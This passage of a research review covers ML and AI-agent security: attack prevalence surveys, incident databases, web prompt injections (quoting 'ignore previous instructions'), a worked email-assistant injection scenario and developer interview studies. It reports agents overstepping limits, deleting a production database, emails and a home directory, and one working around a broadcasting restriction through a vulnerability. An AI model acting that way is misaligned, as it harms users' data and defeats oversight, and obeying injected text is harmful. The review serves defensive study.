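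Counting only the two clear cases gives 1.4% of participants, and counting all five gives 3.6%. If the nine unclear replies were also attacks on models, the share would be 10%. It would also be about 10% if all five attacks happened at the roughly 50 organizations with models in production and only those organizations were counted. None of these is a yearly rate, because the question had no time limit. The researchers may also have missed some attacks because they asked only about the most severe circumvention. Seventeen of the 24 had experienced more than one circumvention, so someone who described a data breach could also have had a less severe attack on a model.

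When explaining their ratings, one participant described another case, in which they had seen users try out different comments to learn which ones set off the spam and abuse filters, then share what they learned. The participant mentioned this under membership inference, but it is evasion by trial and error. Participants in the earlier start-up interviews had also reported simple attacks, including fraud. If a model decides which messages to block or which payments to allow, some people will probably try to get past it.

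### Worries that came before attacks on models

When participants named their most pressing security challenges, the researchers assigned 21 labels for attacks on models, 35 for ordinary security problems such as access control, and 52 for problems with data. The data problems included leaks, sensitive records and the difficulty of sharing data safely. Some of the vaguer answers about data may have referred to poisoning or membership inference, since almost every attack on a model works through data.

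The paper's introduction also lists organizational problems, privacy and ordinary machine learning difficulties among the larger concerns, but the label counts for these groups (20, 16 and 10) do not support that. Attacks on models ranked third of the six groups, which is fairly high for something so few participants had experienced. About half of the participants (49.6%) rated their risk of an attack in the next year as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high.

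### Reasons for dismissing an attack

Participants' explanations show whether they had thought about an attack or ignored it. The table gives common explanations for each attack except backdoors. The researchers left out the backdoor results because they resembled those for poisoning.

| Attack | Why it was relevant | Why it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Matters in this application (10), harms the model's performance (9) | Outsiders cannot reach the data (14), does not fit the use case (9), doubts about the attacker (8) |
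| Evasion | Harms the model's performance (11), leads to wrong decisions (4), easy to carry out (4) | Outsiders cannot reach the data (11), does not fit the use case (10), doubts about the attacker (7) |
| Membership inference | Exposes data (21) | Does not fit the use case (10), data is not sensitive (9) |
| Model stealing | Loss of intellectual property (8), profit for a competitor (5) | Does not fit the use case (13), outsiders cannot query the model (7) |

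Many of these dismissals are sound. One participant's organization collected its training data in its own clinical studies, so an outsider had little chance to poison it. Others replaced their models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worth little. Reasons like these belong in a threat model, even if nobody had written one down. They also fit Grosse and colleagues' later finding that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do.

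Other reasons for dismissing attacks are mistaken. One participant dismissed evasion because the organization protected its data with multifactor login, role-based permissions, logging and encryption. Like the start-up practitioners who pictured an intruder, this participant overlooked that an authorized user can submit an altered input. Five replies about evasion referred to training data, which evasion does not alter. Another participant considered model stealing irrelevant because the model would run on customers' devices, where an attacker would know it anyway. That would make theft easier, so the reason holds only if the company does not mind losing the model.

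Seven people doubted that anyone had a motive to evade their model, and this kind of doubt is harder to judge. They may well have been right, but a company can be wrong about who its attackers are. The people who sabotaged the labels were supposed to be helping to build the model, so a list of likely criminals would not have included them.

### Attacks, knowledge and defenses

The link between threats and defenses mentioned earlier is based on how many of seven measures each organization used, including documentation, human review, incident response and security testing. Organizations tended to use more of these measures if they had experienced circumventions (p = 0.012), expected a higher risk of an attack (p = 0.013) or were further along in using AI (p = 0.004). Company size made no significant difference.

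Organizations may start defending their models after somebody attacks them, but each participant answered only once, so it is unknown which came first. Security testing and incident response also help an organization notice attacks, and what they uncover may lead its staff to expect more. Or a third factor could produce both the attacks and the defenses, as when a bank attracts fraudsters and has auditors who demand documentation. Most of the circumventions were not clearly attacks on models, so the result is weak evidence of how organizations respond to such attacks.

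The 40 participants who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning rated all five real attacks as significantly more relevant than the other 99 did. They did not rate the invented threat significantly higher, which suggests that they were not just more worried about everything. The researchers call it a chicken-and-egg question whether the course caused the concern, since people who are already worried may seek out a course.

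Those 40 may also have had more defenses, but this is less certain. They reported an average of 3.45 measures, compared with 2.72 for the others. The main text gives a p-value of 0.0024 for this difference, but the appendix gives 0.05, which is borderline.

### Incident collections since 2024

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports of AI security incidents with newly collected ones, for a total of 32 incidents. Many stemmed from a failure to follow ordinary good security and privacy practices.

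Some databases are far larger, but most of their entries are not attacks on models. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024, later revised) compared nine collections as of June 2025. The largest, the OECD's, had more than 4,500 entries drawn from research papers and the media, and covers ethical failures and harmful uses of AI as well as attacks on it. The platform huntr had more than 1,500 submissions, but these are reported flaws that may never have been exploited. A collection by MITRE, which maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks, had only 31 case studies.

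Commercial surveys give higher figures. IBM (2025) found that 13% of the organizations it studied had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and IBM (2026) put the share at more than 20%. But all 602 organizations in the later study had suffered some kind of data breach, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*. The later figure therefore shows how often a breach involves AI, not how often an organization using AI is attacked. In the 2025 study, 97% of the organizations with AI breaches lacked proper access controls for AI, so many intruders may not have needed to attack the model itself.

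*Replication of Agentic Security Events*, by Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), separates crimes from demonstrations most clearly. With the help of language models, they collected public reports of incidents involving AI agents from January 2025 to October 2026, checked them against the most detailed source available and kept 199. Of these, 89 were researchers' demonstrations on shipped products, including 76 of prompt injection. Another 72 incidents caused harm in the wild, of which 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. The rest were 28 incidents from companies' own evaluations and 10 attack campaigns described in threat reports.

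In the 62 cases without an attacker, the agent caused the harm through actions it took to complete its task. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database in July 2025. An assistant called OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails after losing track of an instruction to only suggest deletions.

The number of incidents grew from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026, mostly because incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Most incidents with an attacker were demonstrations, so this rise may reflect more research rather than more crime.

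These figures support practitioners who suspect that they hear about prompt injection mainly from researchers. But the 62 to 2 ratio may exaggerate how rare real attacks are. Data loss was the most common harm in the wild, and a company notices when its database disappears. Prompt injection tends to be harder to notice. In 44 of the demonstrations it disclosed data, which leaves the original in place. A victim of the same attack might never find out, and so never report it.

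### Prompt injections on public web pages

Researchers can look for prompt injections aimed at web-browsing agents without waiting for victims to report them, because attackers have to put the instructions on web pages. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion pages each month. Google staff searched for phrases such as "if you are an AI", had a language model judge whether each match was out of place, and checked the results by hand.

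Most of the hidden instructions Google found on web pages were not criminal. Some site owners had added them as a joke, to change an assistant's tone. Others wanted summaries to include certain facts or favor their business, or wanted to keep AI agents away. A few pages contained instructions to steal data, and some contained instructions to delete the files on the user's machine, but these looked like experiments or pranks. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so this could be a rise from a very small number.

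In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million. Including two other sources, they found 15,387 injections in total. Thousands were meant to make scrapers produce garbage, and thousands more were meant to protect personal data or copyright, or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract data, and 9 of those targeted only the system's own instructions. The researchers then had 13 models summarize pages with injections. The models followed the injections in at most 8% of trials when given plain text, and in about 1% or less when the page's structure was preserved.

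Both studies probably undercount skilled attackers. The researchers searched for known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", which a careful attacker would avoid because filters also look for them. This is partly why most of the injections they found were crude. Neither search covered email or private documents. An injection aimed at the email assistant described earlier would be missed because web archives don't record private inboxes.

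### Attacks that nobody notices

An organization that does not monitor its models cannot rule out attacks just because it knows of none. The queries used to steal a model or infer who was in its training data may each look normal. Evasion causes wrong answers, which models also give when no one is attacking them. Poisoning and accidental bad data can be mistaken for each other. One participant in the 2022 survey described a model that got worse after a single family of malware came to dominate its training data. This resembled an attack, but a badly configured filter had caused it.

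The share of organizations that report an attack is the share that were attacked multiplied by the chance that a victim notices and says so. The 3.6% in the survey could mean that 3.6% were attacked and all of them noticed and reported it, or that 36% were attacked and one in ten did. The first case is hard to believe, because none of the 21 practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored a running model for attacks. In IBM's 2025 study, 8% of organizations did not know whether their AI had been compromised, according to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline*.

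An organization that starts looking for attacks later may find that the evidence is gone. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that EU law requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short to catch an attack that builds up slowly. Breaches of all kinds took an average of 247 days to identify and contain, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. With an agent, the manipulated text may exist only while the agent is running. Even an attack that somebody discovers may go unreported, because the EU's duty to report serious incidents depends on harm, not on whether an attacker got in. Pustozerova and colleagues still describe documented attacks as relatively few. They say attackers prefer cheaper methods such as phishing, but the work they cite for this is from 2023 and 2024, before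 agents were common.

The random check that Raff and colleagues suggest can narrow the uncertainty. If reviewers find no attacks among 3,000 randomly chosen predictions, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of all predictions. The check only covers attacks a reviewer would recognize. These may include a reworded scam but probably not a membership inference query. To find attacks like that, the company would need to look at each customer's queries together.

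## Who is responsible for threat modeling a machine learning feature

Threat modeling happens only if it is somebody's job. When a company adds a machine learning feature to a product, that job could fall to at least five groups: its data scientists, the product team, a central security team, the model's provider, and the people who use the feature. Each can plausibly think the job belongs to one of the others.

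### What each candidate knows and can change

The table describes a feature built on a rented model, meaning one the company pays to query on the provider's servers.

| Candidate | What it knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data science team | How it chose and tested the model, and where any extra training data came from | The choice of model, the prompts and any further training |
| Product team | What the feature is for, which data it reads and which actions it can take | The design and the feature's permissions |
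| Central security team | How attackers have tried to get into the company, and which defenses it already has | Logins, network rules and sometimes whether a risky feature may go live |
| Model provider | How it trained the model, and which attacks worked in its own tests | The model and the filters around it |
| User | What they wanted the feature to do | The permissions they grant and the actions they approve |

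When a company rents a model, the provider holds some of this knowledge. Data scientists who train their own model can search the training data for signs of poisoning, but only the provider can do that for a rented model. However, the provider doesn't know what each customer has connected the model to. For the email assistant described earlier, the provider knows how well the model resists prompt injection, while the product team knows that the assistant can send mail.

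### How organizations share the work for ordinary software

Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organizations between August 2022 and February 2023 for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*. The study shows who does threat modeling in organizations that already practice it, in sectors such as finance, transport and energy, but it is not about machine learning.

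A threat modeling session usually included the developers, an architect and the product owner (who decides what the team works on next), with a guide from the security team. Staff who respond to security incidents rarely came, although two participants thought they would be especially useful because they know which weaknesses attackers exploit in practice. A company that copied this arrangement for a machine learning feature would also need to invite a data scientist.

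Most threat modeling sessions took place because a development team asked for one. Some organizations required threat modeling for high-risk applications, but most participants opposed requiring it for all applications because they expected teams to treat it as box-ticking. Without a requirement, though, a team with no interest in security may never ask for a session. Security teams were also too small to help everyone, and some were still working through a backlog of high-risk applications that were already live. Design flaws are hard to fix at that stage.

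One participant thought teams could do threat modeling themselves after seeing it once, except for the "last 5%" that only security experts notice. Teams probably miss more than that when the attacks are on models, and the experts may miss it too, because many security analysts in the 2020 interviews trusted popular machine learning libraries.

Sessions usually produced a report listing threats and recommendations. Follow-up depended mostly on the team, although security staff pursued some severe problems themselves. One participant's product owner did not find the results "exciting enough right now". Penetration tests, in which someone attacks a system with permission, tended to reveal the problems that teams had left unfixed. Another participant said that assuming some other team would act caused more trouble than inconsistent diagrams did.

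Buying software is the closest parallel to renting a model. When organizations bought software, operations staff became the main participants in threat modeling, and the analysis depended on how much the supplier could tell them. Fixes that needed an outside company's help could take long exchanges of emails and phone calls. Threat modeling during procurement was still worthwhile, and in one case it later prevented a ransomware attack.

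These organizations probably do better than most. The Dutch government's cybersecurity center supplied the contacts, most participants were advocates of threat modeling, and none of the organizations had tried it and given up. All the participants worked in security, so the view that the job belongs to developers comes from security staff. This division of work isn't universal. Verreydt and colleagues cite another interview study, on systems that control physical equipment, in which security teams did the threat modeling without the developers.

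### Where experts on AI risk place the duty

A Delphi study collects expert judgments in several anonymous rounds. Between rounds, the researchers show everyone the group's ratings and reasons, and the experts can revise their answers. Anonymity reduces the influence of well-known experts, and reading other people's reasons can clear up disagreements that come from misunderstood definitions. Experts may still move toward the majority view because they see the group's ratings.

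*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round study run for the MIT AI Risk Initiative between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited, 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, and the experts rated only those they knew about. Among the experts, 103 had expertise in the security of AI systems.

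For each risk, the experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). The median rating was 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose models on nearly all the risks, and for governments, regulators and standards bodies on most of them. The experts rated companies that deploy AI in their products or services as a separate category. The paper is inconsistent about users, describing their responsibility as at most moderate in the results section but moderate to high in the discussion.

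The panel also favored holding the model's developer primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. One expert, after seeing the earlier ratings, disagreed with this "consensus view", arguing that the weakness lies in the whole system rather than the model, so the company that deploys it has to manage the risk. On privacy, another expert argued similarly that "responsibility should track control over exposure". The deployer chooses the provider, decides what data to send it and sets how long to keep the records.

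Experts who disagreed replied that upstream companies choose the design and default settings that everyone else inherits. Making a model more resistant to prompt injection protects every product built on it, while a deployer's precautions protect only its own customers.

Both arguments can be right, because the rating combined three things: who should lead the effort, who has the skills and resources, and who contributes to the harm. A model provider could score 5 for its skills while knowing nothing about a particular feature. The result is therefore evidence about who should do most to reduce the risk overall, but not about who should analyze a feature's data flow diagram, since a regulator, for example, can require a threat model but can't realistically write one for every product.

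Most of the panel also worked outside industry. Of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer, 69% were at universities or other research organizations and 4% were at companies developing the most advanced models.

### How model developers divide the work

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, assigns responsibility more widely. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) calls agent security "a shared responsibility" and lists five groups that share it.

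| Group | Its part in securing an agent |
|---|---|
| Model developers | Anticipate how customers will use the model, and work on defenses against prompt injection |
| Deployers | Isolate the agent, limit its access, check its inputs and outputs, and watch for odd behavior |
| Makers of tools and harnesses | Supply parts that others build into their agents |
| Third parties, such as shops and websites | May be able to detect what an agent has authority to do |
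| Users | Decide what to use the agent for and which permissions to grant |

A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, managing its memory and its access to tools. The forum describes it as a natural place to monitor and stop an agent's actions, and says that much of an agent's exposure to attack comes through third-party services. Yet the entry for the makers of tools and harnesses defines them without assigning them any tasks. None of the five groups is responsible for examining the complete design, and the list mostly describes what each group can do, not what it must do. The list also omits governments, which the Delphi panel rated about as responsible as model developers.

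The forum's members have an interest in a division of work that leaves less to them. But giving deployers a large share makes technical sense, because they build the limits on what an injected instruction can do.

### Experts and practitioners

Practitioners often leave threat modeling to someone else. Mink and colleagues interviewed a data science manager at a bank who relied on a separate security team. Some organizations in the 2020 interviews expected their machine learning provider to handle security, and some independent developers leave it to the platform they build on, as the next section describes.

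The Delphi panel's experts want providers to make models safer, and practitioners who point to the provider appear to agree with them. But the panel's ratings don't support these practitioners' conclusion that the provider's duty excuses a company from examining its own feature, a job the provider cannot do. Only the Dutch security specialists clearly assigned this job to the people who design the product, and they were talking about ordinary software.

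Ownership may be unclear even within a company. In ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious about tackling the AI "responsibility gap"*, Vintz calls ownership "very fractured", with data scientists owning the models and an operations team owning the systems that run them. Tenable sells security products, so Vintz has a reason to stress the problem, but the bank manager's account is similar. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, uses "responsibility gap" differently, to mean that the people most exposed to harm are not those most responsible for preventing it, which weakens the incentive to act.

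Saeri and colleagues point out that when several parties share responsibility, each may catch what the others miss, or each may leave the work to the rest, which the paper calls an "accountability sink". For example, if a team with sole responsibility would find a serious flaw 70% of the time, four parties who each checked as carefully, and independently, would all miss it only about 1% of the time (0.3⁴). But if each relied on the other three and found the flaw only 20% of the time, together they would find it 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), which is worse than the one careful team. Sharing helps in this example only if each party finds the flaw at least 26% of the time, and that minimum is higher if they tend to overlook the same things.

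### An email assistant changes hands

Suppose the company building the email assistant rents its model. The provider has trained the model to resist prompt injection and published its test results. The company's data scientists choose this model after comparing how well several models summarize mail. They could assume the provider has handled prompt injection. The provider doesn't know that this customer will let strangers' messages reach a model that can send mail. It could assume that any customer who does so will add restrictions.

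The data scientists give the product team a prompt and accuracy figures. At this stage the assistant only writes summaries. The product team connects it to real mailboxes and, some weeks later, lets it send replies. The data scientists tested the model on ordinary mail, and nobody told them about the replies, but the product team could assume that they had tested it on hostile messages. An injected instruction can now make the assistant send out a customer's invoices, when before it could have spoiled a summary.

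Before release, the security team reviews the logins, the storage of saved mail and the provider's answers to a questionnaire. The team could assume that the data scientists have dealt with anything specific to the model, and the product team could assume that the security team's approval covers the model too. One of the Delphi experts described a similar habit with bias, saying that many developers turn on a cloud platform's detection tool and trust that it works as advertised.

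The user then has to approve each outgoing message. The company could rely on the user to notice a strange one, and the user could assume the company has already screened out dangerous ones. Since people often approve actions without close review, the result may be what the Frontier Model Forum calls an "illusion of oversight".

After release, the data scientists start the monthly training on customers' mail, using a service the provider offers. They could assume that the service rejects harmful examples, while the provider could assume that the company has checked the data. Neither would then catch a fraudster's harmless-looking messages. Somebody should also update the threat model at this point, if there is one. The Dutch participants agreed that threat models need regular updates, but their organizations seldom updated them.

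Everyone in this example did some security work, but the assistant can still leak invoices because it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The forum, borrowing a practitioner's phrase, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The theft needs all three, so the company could reduce the risk by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, limiting how much of the inbox it can reach, or letting it write only to approved recipients. Each option makes the assistant less useful, so somebody has to weigh that loss against the risk. The product team is the best owner for the threat model because only it both knows what the assistant is for and can change its permissions, provided that a data scientist and a security specialist take part and that someone asks the provider which attacks it has tested for.

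## What developers of language model applications and agents do about security

Most practitioners in the earlier studies trained their own models, whereas most people who build AI agents today rent a model from a provider. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that developers working on their own often do not know how someone could attack their agents. Developers at large companies seem to know more, but they have reasons to put other work first.

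### From training a model to renting one

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of a shift from building models to using existing ones. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or on trial, and surveyed the builders of 86 such agents. About 70% of the surveyed agents used an existing model without further training. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 17 used a closed model, which customers cannot download. In the 2020 interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues, 18 of 28 organizations built their own models. The direction of the shift is clear, but the samples are too different to show how large it has been.

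Renting a model changes which attacks a developer needs to worry about. Model stealing harms the provider, which owns the model. The developer cannot check the original training data for poisoning, but still decides what text the model reads, which tools it can use and who can send it requests. Prompt injection therefore matters more to these developers than model stealing. Theft of an API key, the secret code the provider uses to identify which account to bill, also matters more.

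The teams that Pan and colleagues studied mostly handled security by limiting what their agents could do. About 68% of the agents took at most 10 steps before a person stepped in. Some teams released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes did less harm there and colleagues could watch it. Their biggest challenge was reliability, which the same limits also helped with. These were probably leading teams, since the researchers found them largely through their own contacts and through events and courses on building agents.

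### Independent developers in China

For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 Chinese developers who built agents alone or in small teams, without an employer or client. The researchers recruited participants from May to July, presumably in 2025, since the paper appeared in early June 2026. Twenty participants came from the social network Rednote, and only one had a background in security or privacy. The interviewers asked what participants understood by security and privacy, what they did about both at each stage of development, and what stopped them from doing more.

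Only one participant raised prompt injection without being asked about it. Eleven did not know of risks such as evasion or the reverse engineering of a model even when the interviewers brought them up. But 16 participants mentioned the kinds of attack that Google lists among AI risks, and 8 recognized that people could attack an agent with carefully worded prompts. Given these counts, which are their own, Zhang and colleagues go too far in describing the developers as "blind to security vulnerabilities like prompt injection and evasion".

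One of those eight had seen a direct prompt injection. A viewer typed "developer mode" to the participant's "digital human", then told it that it was a cat and should meow 100 times, and it started meowing. Some of these developers knew the attack but perhaps not its name, so counting who names prompt injection understates what they know. The start-up interviews by Bieringer and colleagues include the opposite case, a participant who knew the word "backdoor" but not the attack.

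Their understanding of prompt injection was still incomplete. In the examples the paper quotes, a user types to the agent. None involves instructions hidden in a document or web page, although Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of such instructions on the public web. The participant who mentioned prompt injection without being asked compared it to attacks on databases, a comparison the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned developers against.

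Not knowing about the other two risks is less serious for people who rent a model, because reverse engineering mainly threatens the provider and evasion matters mostly when a product uses the model to block or approve something.

Nine of the 28 participants put off security and privacy work until their product grew or faced a concrete threat. Ten assigned responsibility to others, such as platforms, model providers or users. One said of anything on a cloud platform, "that's their problems and responsibilities", but had noticed that platforms make developers sign an agreement stating the opposite. Twenty-one participants rarely read documents such as privacy policies before connecting a service, so most would not have known what their providers had agreed to do.

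Thirteen developers built safeguards by hand, including their own encryption code and software to remove personal details from text. They mostly attributed this to a lack of security education, which left them unaware of existing tools. Homemade encryption may be less safe than a well-tested library because a mistake can leave data readable without causing any visible fault.

### Mistaking model errors for security risks

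When the interviewers asked about security and privacy, participants often talked about the model's mistakes, which are real problems even without an attacker. They worried about made-up facts, copyright issues and harmful content, such as telling a child how to make a bomb.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the confusion to how these developers judged risk. Sixteen saw themselves as their users' peers and their work as a passion or an experiment. Participants relied on users' feedback to find problems, but users who complain about a wrong answer may never notice that their data has leaked.

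Testing with ordinary messages can measure how often an agent makes mistakes, but not how easily someone can make it misbehave. Suppose an agent does something harmful in response to one ordinary message in 10,000. A developer who tries 500 ordinary messages has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But an attacker who finds a wording that works one time in ten needs about ten attempts, and can then try the same wording on other people's agents.

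Some precautions work against both problems, which limits the damage from confusing them. Ten participants dealt with the model's unpredictability by making their agents follow fixed steps. If the email assistant described earlier always summarizes a message and then stops, it cannot forward invoices, either on a stranger's instruction or by mistake.

### Developers at IBM

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who built agents for customer support, IT and other uses. All of them had worked on the risks of their agents, so they were probably more aware of risk than most developers. They also had more support than independent developers, because IBM has an AI ethics board and tools for overseeing its AI systems.

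Before the interview, each participant chose the three of eight principles, such as reliability or fairness, that most concerned them for their product. They also rated how relevant various risks were. The researchers then picked five of the relevant risks at random for the participant to rank and explain.

The last task was a bow-tie analysis of one risk that the participant's team had tried to reduce. The participant wrote the risk in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then added the controls that acted on each. For the email assistant, the risk might be that it sends private data to a stranger. One cause is an injected instruction, which a rule limiting the assistant to approved addresses would block. One consequence is that a customer's confidential invoices leak, and a ten-minute delay on outgoing mail would give someone a chance to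 prevent this. Bow-tie analysis is similar to threat modeling, but it starts from a risk the team already knows about, so it is less likely to reveal risks nobody has considered.

Participants raised ten risks in all. The table shows six of them.

| Risk | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results | 19 |
| Actions that are hard to explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of personal or company information | 14 |
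| Attacks on connected resources, or damage to them | 10 |
| The agent breaking its own rules | 8 |
| Unauthorized use of the agent | 3 |

The 10 participants counted as raising attacks on connected resources included some who were worried about accidents. In one example, IBM's cybersecurity team flagged an IT agent for trying to find and delete a root folder, with no sign that an attacker was involved. The researchers grouped attacks with errors, much as the independent developers did, so fewer than 10 participants may have had an attacker in mind.

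Developers may, however, have been more aware of attacks than the interviews showed. A participant who chose fairness, accountability and transparency as their three principles had little reason to bring up attackers. The rankings suggest that developers take attacks seriously once someone lists them as a risk. Of the first 33 participants in the paper's table, nine had attacks on external resources among their five risks. If the table lists each person's risks in ranked order, as the quotations suggest, two of the nine put that risk first and one put it last, and its average position was slightly above the middle.

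Participants mostly ranked risks by their effect on the product. Fourteen considered how well the agent would perform its task, 13 considered whether users would adopt it, and 11 considered regulation. One prioritized the risk of exposing personal data because clients always worried about it. Participants would probably rank a risk lower if no client mentioned it and it did not visibly harm performance, which can be true of prompt injection until someone exploits it.

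### Why safer agents were less autonomous

Agents are useful because they choose their own actions, but this also allows them to do harm. Many of the IBM developers made their agents safer by limiting those choices. Fifteen fixed some of the agent's steps or restricted the form of its answers. Eight limited which tools it could use or how it could use them, seven required a person to confirm or revise its actions, and five gave it easier tasks. One participant's team replaced a flexible agent with a "predefined workflow". Another let an agent use a confidential sales database and Google Search, but not together, so that nothing from the database could end up in a search.

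These restrictions work even when the model misunderstands or ignores an instruction. For example, an injected instruction cannot give the agent a tool that the developer has disconnected. Many developers also wrote rules into the agent's prompt, but eight worried that the agent would break them, and one said that such constraints "are not really constraints". An injected instruction can override these rules.

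The restrictions also reduced what the product could do. Twelve participants said that safety measures conflicted with the agent's performance, and one said of the agent's tools, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Twenty-two said that safety measures added engineering work, which continued after release because developers had to update the measures against new prompt injections.

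Responsibility was also unclear. Fifteen participants said that some risks lay in parts that other teams had built or were otherwise outside their job. One participant's team depended on a tool whose code introduced a vulnerability. Fixing it was "not a priority" for the team that had built the tool, so the participant's team had to look for a workaround.

### How developers judged their controls

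The IBM developers often could not tell whether their safety measures worked. Ten had trouble assessing risk, partly because they lacked agreed correct answers to test against. A participant whose agent did legal and compliance work said there was "almost no way" to call an answer correct or incorrect. Another needed real examples from a client but could not get enough. Some participants doubted that results on general benchmarks would hold in a live system, where unexpected things happen.

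Seventeen participants worried that the safety measures were inconsistent. Many teams used a second language model to check the first one's work, but the checker can also make mistakes, and one participant described it as "introducing another point of failure". A checker may still catch many ordinary errors. It is less dependable against an attacker, because a hostile message that fools the first model may also fool the checker if both read it.

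Most of these difficulties concern whether the agent does its job correctly. A developer could solve them without learning how the agent responds to an attack, because learning that requires attacking it. One participant reported finding during testing that an attacker could take over the agent and the system it was running on. Lee and colleagues do not report how many teams ran such tests. They suggest that language models could help developers attack their own agents, which would at least reduce the effort involved.

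### Builders of coding agents

Developers of software engineering agents, which write, test and repair code, are among the most technically skilled practitioners in any of these studies. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 of these developers at 12 organizations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies.

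Some interviewees' teams were reluctant to add safeguards that might reduce performance, even though they recognized the danger. "Everyone knows it is dangerous," one said, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". In one production system, an agent worked for nearly an hour, wrote several scripts and found a vulnerability that let it get around a restriction on broadcasting messages. In another incident, an agent started several thousand helper agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. Lyu and colleagues do not report how many interviewees put performance first, so these accounts show only that some teams with plenty of expertise do so.

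Neither incident involved an attacker, but both show why a rule in a prompt is a weak defense. Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important limits outside the prompt. For example, a separate program can inspect each action before it runs, or the agent can work in an isolated environment with only the permissions it needs. Of the practitioners surveyed, 80.8% rated this approach as effective. They were giving an opinion of the approach, not reporting that they used it, and many of the interviewees who took risks might have given the same answer.

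These teams worked hard to test their agents' performance. One built its own benchmarks for "almost every feature". But another interviewee pointed out that existing tests mostly check whether code works, and Lyu and colleagues add that qualities such as security may have no agreed test. A team that judges each new version by its benchmark scores will notice if a safeguard lowers performance, but may not be able to tell how much protection it provides.

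A product built on a rented model can also change without its developers changing anything. Interviewees said that a provider's update could make the whole system better or worse. They were talking about performance, but an update could also weaken security, for instance if an agent that used to ignore an injected instruction starts to follow it. A team that checks for prompt injection only once, before release, would miss the change.

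Better models can also lead teams to remove protections. One interviewee described older workarounds as "shackles" that held back newer models. Removing a workaround may make sense if it only corrected the model's mistakes. But fixed steps like those the independent developers used may also be the only defense against an injected instruction, and an accuracy test would not show that.

People who use coding agents are also well aware of the dangers. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% of developers knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. More than 60% were very or extremely concerned about each of several dangers, including leaked passwords and unsafe commands. Developers with greater concerns were sometimes more likely to have privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details before writing a prompt. But the researchers tested 80 pairs of concerns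 and safeguards and found no link in any of them. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved agents' actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven types of action.

### Exposed keys in iPhone apps

Developers may not do what they say in interviews. *Mind your key* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested developers' products instead. The researchers chose 444 free iPhone apps that used a language model from a list they had collected in October 2025. They ran each app on a phone whose internet traffic they could read, sent a test message and looked for anything in the traffic that would let an outsider use the model at the developer's expense. When they found something, they sent a single harmless request to check whether it worked.

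It worked for 282 of the apps (64%). Of these, 54 sent the developer's API key in readable form. Another 92 kept the key on the developer's server, as providers recommend, but the server passed on requests from anyone who knew its address. The other 136 required a token, a temporary pass that the researchers could copy and reuse.

The 64% probably overstates the problem. Many apps with a login give the user's phone a token of this kind, which someone can copy and use until it expires. The flaw is serious if the token effectively never expires, as in one app whose tokens were valid for 100 years. Excluding the token group, 146 apps (33%) had a clear flaw. Some apps blocked the researchers from reading their traffic, so a few more may have had the same flaw.

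Gao and colleagues told the developers of all 282 apps what was wrong and how to fix it, then repeated the requests 90 days later. They report that 28% of the apps had fixed the problem and that 72% "remained exploitable". Their detailed results show something different:

| Result after 90 days | Apps with an exposed key or open server (146) | Apps with a reusable token (136) |
|---|---|---|
| The old request still worked | 36 | 30 |
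| The server refused it | 27 | 51 |
| The server was unreachable | 47 | 36 |
| Another error, or too many requests | 36 | 19 |

Only 66 of the 282 apps (23%) were still exploitable in the test. Another 78 (28%) count as fixed, but in 51 of these the server rejected an expired token, which it might have done without any action by the developer. The other 27 are the clearest fixes, because someone canceled an exposed key (15) or added a login check to an open server (12). These 27 make up 18% of the 146 apps with a clear flaw. In at least 25% of the 146, the developer had definitely not fixed the flaw. For the rest, nobody can tell whether the developer fixed it, abandoned the app or had a broken server that day.

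Among apps with a clear result, 15 of at most 20 exposed keys no longer worked, while only 12 of 43 open servers had gained a login check. Canceling a key takes minutes, but adding a login check means changing both the server and the app. Gao and colleagues explained both problems in their message, so a lack of information alone does not account for the difference. Developers may have lacked the skill or time for the harder repair. Some providers may also have canceled exposed keys themselves.

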